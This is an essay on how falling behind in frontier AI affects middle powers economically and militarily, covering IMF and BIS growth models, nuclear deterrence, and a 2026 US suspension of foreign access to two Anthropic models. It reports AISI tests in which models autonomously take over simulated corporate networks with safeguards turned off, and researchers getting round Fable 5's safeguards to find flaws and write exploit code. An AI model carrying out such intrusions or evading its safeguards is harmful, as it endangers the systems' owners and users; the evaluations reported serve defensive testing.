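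Davidson's calculation for a single company gives an idea of how much physical capital a leader would need. He puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake everybody else. He first expected doubling to take about a year. He later found faster growth more plausible, but he would still bet against a company managing it.

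### What would make a lead permanent

A lead would become permanent only if the leader's growth advantage survived every later attempt to copy its technology. Davidson expects the leader's growth to slow as it approaches the limits of what technology can do. The others would then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to take control of something they could not reproduce. His example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could make its economic lead permanent.

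One country outgrowing the rest is a remote prospect, but a state could suffer badly from junior status long before then, because thirty years of slower growth would be enough to change its security and influence. At present, though, the measured lag in models implies a delay of several months. It does not by itself imply slower growth, and the delay does little harm unless growth becomes extraordinarily fast.

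The present lag also depends on decisions that middle powers don't control. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies. In April, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, although some other Chinese developers had become more open. A treaty that stopped China from developing frontier AI would cut off the main source of the free models that let countries such as Brazil or Germany stay only a few months behind.

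## The IMF's model of unequal gains from AI

Two countries can download the same open-weight model and still get very different amounts of output from it. *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that if AI proves highly productive, it will raise output over ten years by 5.4 per cent in the United States and by 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. This difference is far smaller than what it would take for one country to produce 99 per cent of the world's output.

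### How the model works

Each country's gain depends on its exposure, its preparedness and its access to AI.

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work. It is about 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation that runs from 0 to 1. The United States scores 0.77, Germany 0.75, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. Access covers chips, data centres, data and software. In the main scenarios it equals 1 everywhere, so no country faces restrictions.

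The model multiplies these together and compares the result with the United States:

*T = T(US) × (preparedness × exposure) / (US preparedness × US exposure) × access*

Here *T* is the gain in total factor productivity, meaning the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In services and other activities that countries don't trade with each other, exposure is 0.67 in the United States, 0.43 in China and 0.47 in low-income countries. China's productivity gain in these activities is 53 per cent of the American gain, mostly because fewer of its jobs suit AI. The gain in low-income countries is only 32 per cent of the American gain, mostly because they are less prepared, with a preparedness score of 0.35.

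Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. The model has eight regions, each with three sectors: one that uses AI heavily, such as finance and computing, one for other traded goods, and one for whatever is not traded internationally, such as health care and construction. Output rises by more than productivity because companies invest more as productivity rises, and some of the extra demand reaches other countries through trade. In the high scenario, world productivity is 2.4 per cent higher after ten years and world output is nearly 4 per cent higher.

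The size of the American gain is an assumption, and economists' estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI can profitably take over 4.6 per cent of tasks and cut their labour costs by 27 per cent. Because labour is only part of total cost, this would raise American productivity by about 0.7 per cent in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same method but assume 30 per cent of tasks and a 40 per cent saving in labour costs, which gives 6.8 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues use 1.5 per cent in their low scenario and 4.3 per cent in their high one.

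| Region | Rise in output after ten years, high scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies (Japan, South Korea, Britain and others) | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
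| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction puts the American figure at 5.6 per cent, but its results section has 5.4. *The global impact of AI*, a column in which Cerutti and colleagues summarised the work, also has 5.4.

In the high scenario, the United States ends the decade about 2.6 per cent further ahead of low-income countries than it would have been without AI. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year grows by that much in ten or eleven months. A poor country could offset the difference by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year of the decade for other reasons.

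### What the model can tell a junior state

The formula doesn't account for whether a country develops frontier AI. The United States comes first because so many Americans work in offices and its infrastructure is good. China has the second-best AI developers but gains less than Japan, which has no frontier developer. The table therefore can't show the loss from being junior in AI, only the loss from having weak institutions or jobs that benefit less from AI.

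Access is the only input that junior status would change. In a further scenario, Cerutti and colleagues cut access from 1 to 0.5 for low-income countries and for all emerging markets except China, because export controls or geopolitical rivalry might keep advanced chips and data from them. This halves their productivity gains. Their output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, from roughly 3 per cent to 2, while the advanced economies and China are barely affected. The United States then gains more than three times as much as low-income countries.

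The halving is an assumption too, so the scenario estimates how much a restriction of that size would matter, but not how likely it is. It also leaves every rich country with full access. The emerging markets lost about a third of their output gain. If the EU lost the same proportion, it would lose about 1.5 per cent of output, more than the whole difference between the EU and the United States in the table. On these numbers, a rich middle power should worry much more about keeping its supply of AI than about who invented it.

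### How long the gap might last

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, looked for the same divergence in past data. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) compared how fast 16 industries grew in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Industries that can use a lot of AI, such as finance and education, did better relative to industries such as farming and transport in countries that were better prepared for AI. In a country one standard deviation better prepared, the difference in growth between industries highly exposed to AI and those barely exposed was about two percentage points wider.

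They then worked out what the same improvement in preparedness would do for each country, given its mix of industries. The effect was smallest in Cambodia. Compared with Cambodia, growth would rise by 0.6 percentage points more in the average advanced economy and 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gained the most because of their banks, and Norway did poorly because it relies on oil and gas.

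This is weak evidence about AI. ChatGPT had been available only since November 2022, and just a third of companies in an April 2023 survey said they regularly used generative AI in any part of the business. The study didn't measure AI use, and countries with good digital infrastructure may have had a strong year in finance and education for reasons unrelated to AI.

In a second BIS study, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues project that if AI added 0.5 per cent a year to American productivity, output after ten years would have risen by over two percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If the emerging economies closed half of their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would fall below one point. These results closely resemble the IMF's but don't independently confirm them, because both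 projections use the same preparedness index and build on the same measure of exposure.

Usage data suggest that the gap within poor countries is wider than the averages imply. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, studied five rounds of data, up to February 2026, on how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI. They value the working time AI now saves at 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. In developing economies, almost all of that value came from a small group of professionals. The time saved may not turn into extra output, since people may spend it on something less useful. The customers of one American company are also not typical of a country's workers.

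*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models the divergence between well-prepared and poorer economies as temporary, though it may last a long time. Well-prepared economies adopt AI early and grow right away. Poorer ones adopt it later, and in the meantime their cost of capital rises, so they may pay more to borrow before AI has made them more productive. Reforms that improve skills and productivity bring adoption forward and make the eventual gains larger.

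History suggests that a "temporary" gap could last a working lifetime. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) followed countries through 1,097 five-year periods to see how long they took to leave the bottom group. On average, it took 16 years for capital per worker, 32 for education and skills, and 44 for productivity. Countries with below-average skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group. Imam and Temple don't claim that schooling caused the difference, but their figures give reason to doubt that cheap AI will close the gap by itself, since poor countries have usually found it easier to buy machines than to use them well.

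### A few per cent or an explosion

Economists have studied much faster growth than this. In a 2021 report, Davidson defined "explosive growth" as at least 30 per cent a year. The table starts each economy at 100 and assumes that the United States would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI.

| Scenario | Output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent growth, no AI | 122 |
| IMF low scenario | 124 |
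| IMF high scenario | 128 |
| 10 per cent growth | 259 |
| 30 per cent growth | 1,379 |

To reach the IMF's high scenario, the American economy would need to grow by only about 2.5 per cent a year.

The estimates differ mostly because each approach expects people to go on doing a different amount of work. Suppose AI could do a share *a* of all work instantly and for free, and people moved to the remaining tasks. If the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output rises to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level. The maximum gain is then 5 per cent with Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of tasks, and 43 per cent with Aghion and Bunel's 30 per cent. A 43 per cent gain would be remarkable over a decade but not explosive. At 90 per cent of tasks output could rise tenfold, and the limit grows without bound as the share approaches 100 per cent.

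That is why the share of tasks that machines can do probably matters more for growth than how well they do each one. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its account of an IMF workshop. It lists electricity supply, slow-moving organisations and jobs that require a person's physical presence among the factors that could hold growth back.

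The IMF's model also leaves out the feedback that produces accelerating growth. Cerutti and colleagues set in advance how much AI improves productivity, so in their model a richer country can't use its output to build better AI, and machines can't replace workers throughout the economy. Barhoumi and colleagues consider AI that automates AI research, and think growth could then stay bounded or explode.

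Even very capable AI might not produce explosive growth. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares a limited rise in productivity with "transformative AI", and adds a case in which the technology works but growth stalls for lack of demand. The model behind these scenarios has two kinds of household, which spend different shares of any extra income. If income moves from workers who spend most of their wages to owners who save, companies could have no reason to build more capacity.

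Investors are not expecting an explosion either. If they were, they should want higher interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later are less willing to save now. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign of this in current real interest rates. Investors can be wrong, but they have money at stake, and their view seems closer to the IMF's than to Davidson's.

Still, the IMF's figures aren't evidence against explosive growth, because the model excludes it from the start. They also rest on studies of what AI could do several years ago. Epoch AI's capability index has risen a good deal since the paper came out in April 2025. If AI can now do a larger share of tasks, even the high scenario may be too low.

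The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) draws a more alarming comparison, with the Industrial Revolution. Regions had almost no income gap between them in 1800, and industrialisation then drove their incomes far apart. The gap in the IMF's model is too small to do that, since even if the United States pulled 2.6 per cent further ahead of low-income countries every decade for a century, it would finish only 30 per cent further ahead. Repeating the nineteenth-century divergence would take much larger differences in growth, and probably some obstacle that kept other countries from copying the leaders.

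### The case that users gain most

Inventors have usually kept very little of what their inventions were worth. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers, mainly because competitors copied new products and prices fell. If AI companies did no better, foreign users would keep nearly 98 dollars of every 100 dollars of value created by their use of American AI, and a country would lose fairly little by not having a frontier developer of its own.

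So far, users have benefited from falling prices. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has dropped by over 99 per cent.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a related idea to the rise of great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries get ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy. The more common view is that they get ahead by dominating the newest industries. Spreading a technology that widely takes decades and depends on training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

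In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. But the United States became the leading economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained many mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

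Ding's cases are better evidence that inventing a technology isn't enough than that inventing it doesn't matter. The United States was also the leading inventor of computers, so its success doesn't show whether inventing them mattered. Each of his contenders was a large industrial power that could make the technology itself if it had to, unlike a middle power that depended entirely on foreign AI.

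Early figures on AI fit his argument. The Asset's *Diffusion not just innovation to determine AI impact* reports that in a recent year roughly 16 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI every month, and that the countries adopting it fastest were not the ones developing it. Using a chatbot once a month is a low bar, though. Imam and Temple give two examples of what separates adoption from productive use. Early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit and repair shops. Mobile phones, though invented elsewhere, spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala, who used them to find out which market was paying best before they landed their catch.

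*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that people have mistaken a contest between companies for one between countries. OpenAI and its rivals often win customers at each other's expense, but a country doesn't become poorer because a hospital elsewhere uses AI well. The essay also argues that the idea of an arms race harms middle powers, because it makes their choice look like one between Washington and Beijing when they should be deciding which parts of the AI supply chain to make, buy or protect.

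The essay gives Vietnam and India as examples. Vietnam supports a national technology company, FPT, and research on models for its own language, while still working with foreign partners. India has built public digital systems that it now sells abroad. The essay adds that a country that plans early enough has some alternative for most components of AI.

### When users could lose their share

These arguments depend on users being able to keep buying AI and to choose between sellers. An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose the best AI is worth 100 a year to a German factory, and an open-weight model is worth 80 after the cost of running it. The seller of the best system can charge no more than 20, or the factory will switch, so the factory keeps at least 80. If the open model falls behind and is worth only 40, the seller can charge up to 60. If open models disappear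 and nobody else sells a comparable system, the seller could charge nearly the full 100.

In practice a company rarely knows what its product is worth to each customer, so even under a monopoly users would keep some of that value. But a larger frontier premium would reduce a junior state's income, even if the state never lost access.

The IMF's projections can't show this loss because the model leaves out foreign ownership and fixes companies' mark-ups in advance, so a supplier can't raise its mark-up when customers have no alternative. Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent doesn't rule the loss out either. His figure is an average for a whole economy in which rivals could usually copy an innovation, and most of the customers who gained from American inventions were American. Barhoumi and colleagues think that economies of scale in computing and data could create a market where the winner takes most of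 the profit.

The Bennett School essay objects to zero-sum thinking but raises much of the same concern. It describes concentrated markets as a source of vulnerability and accuses Washington of using its control of important infrastructure to punish those who don't comply. It recommends that governments support open models, enforce competition law and consider dependence when they buy AI for public services. It also notes that Britain has chosen AI as an industry in which to grow its own companies, while signalling that it will go easier on the dominant technology firms.

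Ding's history also differs from the present in how much control buyers have over the technology. A manufacturer that bought a machine tool in 1890 owned it, and the seller couldn't stop it working. A company that rents a frontier model can lose access to it overnight, as foreign customers of two American models found in June 2026. A downloaded open-weight model is closer to the machine tool. A middle power's gains from AI are therefore safest in work that such a model can do well enough, and least safe in work that only the best system can do.

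## Claude Mythos and the military cost of falling behind

Losing access to a rented AI model could hurt an army more than it would hurt a factory. A state that gave up nuclear weapons could still build good tanks and aircraft and rely on an ally to deter a nuclear attack, as West Germany did. But a state that fell behind in AI could fall behind in several military tasks at once, because the same general-purpose model could look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, translate intercepted messages, pick out targets and speed up weapons production.

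The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in 2026 that it was using frontier AI to translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data, according to LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good*. GCHQ has also drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence system built on AI agents. The public evidence is much better for cyber operations than for targeting or arms production, because testers can run a model on a simulated network and count how often it succeeds.

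### What the British tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where it started with access. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

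AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did.

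| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
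| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

These tests provide little evidence about how the models would perform against well-defended targets. The first two networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off an important Windows protection, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The article also notes that the network was small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

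Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that AI threatens a hospital or ministry with neglected security, but much weaker evidence about an actively monitored military network.

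### Why a few months matter more in cyber conflict

The value of a defender's model depends partly on what the attacker has, so a seven-month-old model can be less useful for defense even though it translates a contract as well as it did when it was new.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), however, two security companies rated it on a par with leading American models at finding software flaws and investigating attacks. One of them, Graphistry, suspected that it had been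 distilled from American models, and the developer did not comment.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare, but a state with only open models is in the most danger during those months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The estimate is rough because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat the trend.

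Such a difference may not matter against a very weak or very strong network, but it could decide the outcome against one in between. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors always did. A government that could test its network only with the older model might conclude that the network was safe. Catching up a few months later wouldn't recover any secrets lost in the meantime.

### How defenders could recover

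Attackers have to find a flaw and then write code to exploit it, while defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it. The newest models seem to have less of an advantage at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in tests that mostly measure exploitation, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. According to the review, its lead in finding flaws is much less certain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked and widely used piece of software, had already scanned it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. A junior state could therefore do a good deal of its own checking with an older model, though it might waste more time on false alarms.

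It would also benefit from software fixes made by others. If Mozilla fixes its Firefox browser with the help of a frontier model, users in Brazil and Germany get the same update as users in California. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. Epoch AI cautions that the increase may reflect higher spending on finding flaws as well as a better model. Either way, users are safer if they install the fixes quickly.

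Governments also run old or custom-made systems that no foreign company will repair. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed the growing danger on organisations that had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, and did not think AI had created new kinds of attack. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that he named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. Chinese models trail American ones, so his warning suggests that an attacker doesn't need the best model if the victim's systems are old enough.

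The Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. Parts of the British department were offline for days afterwards. The press reports don't identify the models the attackers used, so it's unclear from these cases whether access to frontier AI made a difference.

In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, expects a "painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI in their defence, followed by a better position overall. The NCSC has since proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would search for weaknesses while others responded to attacks. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, an executive at a cybersecurity company asked whether anyone would act on what the agents found.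 A middle power that bought the best model but had too few engineers to repair its own systems would know more about its weaknesses but not be much safer.

### Could AI cancel out nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons might compensate for weakness in AI, as long as AI doesn't make them easy to destroy. A nuclear force survives partly because submarines are hard to find and mobile launchers keep moving. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, AI could follow launchers by satellite and detect submarines by combining data from many sensors and picking up faint traces, such as wakes or tiny temperature changes. But AI will also help the side hiding its weapons, according to the essay. That side could feed false images into an enemy's satellite data or send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

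James Fearon, an American political scientist, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI could undo nuclear deterrence only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. Nobody could rehearse the operation, so even a very capable AI system would have no real data from which to estimate the chance of success.

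The survival formula supports him, even when the attacker almost never misses.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 50 survives | At least one of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% | 3% |

An attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would still face about a 5 per cent risk that at least one survived. Denis Healey thought a 5 per cent risk of retaliation was enough to deter the Russians.

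The formula assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. A mixed force of submarines and mobile launchers reduces this risk. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of exposing all the submarines and an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing all the mobile launchers, it has only a 4 per cent chance of exposing both. But the submarines and launchers might depend on the same command system, and an attacker who disabled it could stop the whole force from firing.

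Fearon answers that a country can keep its command systems off outside networks and protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that any disruption to command would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, since a country can deliver a nuclear weapon by other means. Russia is already developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because it worries about American defences.

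His argument is convincing about a deliberate first strike against a large, varied force, but less reassuring about a crisis. The defender can't run a full test either, so it may not know whether its submarines are still hidden. Two other contributors to the volume, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, point out that beliefs matter as much as real capabilities. A government that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. The Modern War Institute essay adds that automated warning systems could move faster than human judgement, although the United States and China have both promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

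### What China's nuclear weapons would cover

China's nuclear weapons would protect it from the worst consequences of falling behind. Fearon compares China to North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. China has a far larger nuclear force. Even if American AI produced enormous economic growth and excellent conventional weapons, an American government could not safely use those weapons to overthrow China's.

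Nuclear weapons are much less useful against smaller attacks. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war is hard to believe because such a war risks destroying everyone. The United States later adopted "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out nuclear war. If an American AI system stole Chinese weapons designs or shut down a port for a day, Beijing couldn't credibly threaten to destroy Los Angeles. It would need its own cyber forces, which would depend on AI, where it had accepted junior status.

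A conflict over Taiwan falls somewhere in between. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. China could keep bidding after losing ships and aircraft, but it would prefer to avoid those losses. Better AI targeting could decide the early fighting, forcing the side without it to choose sooner between backing down and raising the risk of nuclear war.

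A treaty that restricted Chinese AI but not American AI could also speed up China's nuclear build-up, which already worries Washington, so the United States, as well as China, has a reason to prefer a limit that applies equally to both.

In the acceptance test, nuclear weapons reduce *F − J* because they rule out conquest, but China could still refuse junior status because it has a good chance of reaching the frontier.

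### What an American guarantee would cover

If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI does little to weaken the nuclear protection that South Korea, Japan and Germany get from the United States. An American missile can deter an invasion of South Korea even if South Korea has no frontier AI developer. The guarantee still depends on the United States' willingness to take risks for an ally, as it did when West Germany joined the NPT.

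Cyber attacks are harder for an alliance to deter. LBC reports that the NCSC deals with about four nationally significant attacks a week, and an alliance can't threaten war over each one. Mueller adds that victims may not know who attacked them, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. An ally would have to provide most of its protection before an attack, through access to the best models, early warnings and help repairing vulnerable systems.

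Britain already gets some of this, since AISI can test leading models before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they work together. They could share warnings and engineers even without a frontier model. But access to the best models is easier to lose than a nuclear guarantee. A government would have to break openly with an ally to withdraw a guarantee, whereas a company can suspend an account in minutes, perhaps on its government's orders.

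The United States might also withhold some military AI from a loyal ally. South Korea has plans to destroy North Korean weapons with conventional missiles, and the Modern War Institute essay raises the question of how much more dangerous a crisis would become if AI helped South Korea find those weapons. Washington could hesitate to share such a system for much the same reason it hesitates over uranium enrichment.

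For conventional war, using AI well may matter more than inventing it. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, which adopted drones early, bought many of them from Turkey and Israel, and used them to help retake Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks AI's most important military effect may be to help some countries produce arms much more efficiently, which would depend more on their politics and organisation than on the AI. He also guesses that better targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. If so, a middle power with good imported weapons could remain fairly secure.

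Fearon expects battlefield AI to be most useful against states with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally, so those states would be in the most danger. Many of them joined the NPT assuming that conventional forces would be enough. If AI made those forces much less effective, giving up nuclear weapons would turn out to have been a bigger sacrifice than it seemed in 1968, and some of these states might want the option back.

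## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two American models

America's allies have had its nuclear guarantee for decades, but in June 2026 they lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in a single evening. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to deny foreigners access to both models, with no exception for allies. It lifted the order less than three weeks later.

### Who had Mythos before June

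At first Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it shared the model with roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names nine of them, all American: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.

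Britain's AISI was able to test the model, but European banks had no access to it, and the French developer Mistral began work on its own model in response. In Singapore, a member of a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused. India's finance minister and Japan's financial regulator both met banks that month to discuss the danger from Mythos.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company wanted partners whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Foreign organisations therefore had access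 because an American company had chosen them, and no alliance entitled them to keep it.

### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It didn't give details of the security concern.

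Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the first failure at 9:59 that evening, almost three in the morning in London and less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept working, and the error message pointed Willison to one of them, Opus 4.8.

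The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order took Fable 5 away from allies without keeping the reported capability from anyone.

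The department reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated policy changes and noted that the ban had shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

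*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. On the same day, the CIA director compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

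OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. A foreign customer could therefore be denied access to a new American model even without a formal export control.

### Whether the order was legal

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau,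 later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the department had based it on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

The law probably does not reach this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation the department cited covers military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The rules also count a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

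The department could reply that answers are enough, because a rival can train its own model on them. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the same rules don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it.

Four members of Congress from both parties asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's notice procedure (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A lawsuit followed on 23 June. These doubts gave allies little practical help, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and disputed it afterwards.

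### How allies and partners responded

Britain perhaps had the best claim to an exemption, since AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the prime minister's office spent the weekend lobbying the White House and learned that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports that Washington refused.

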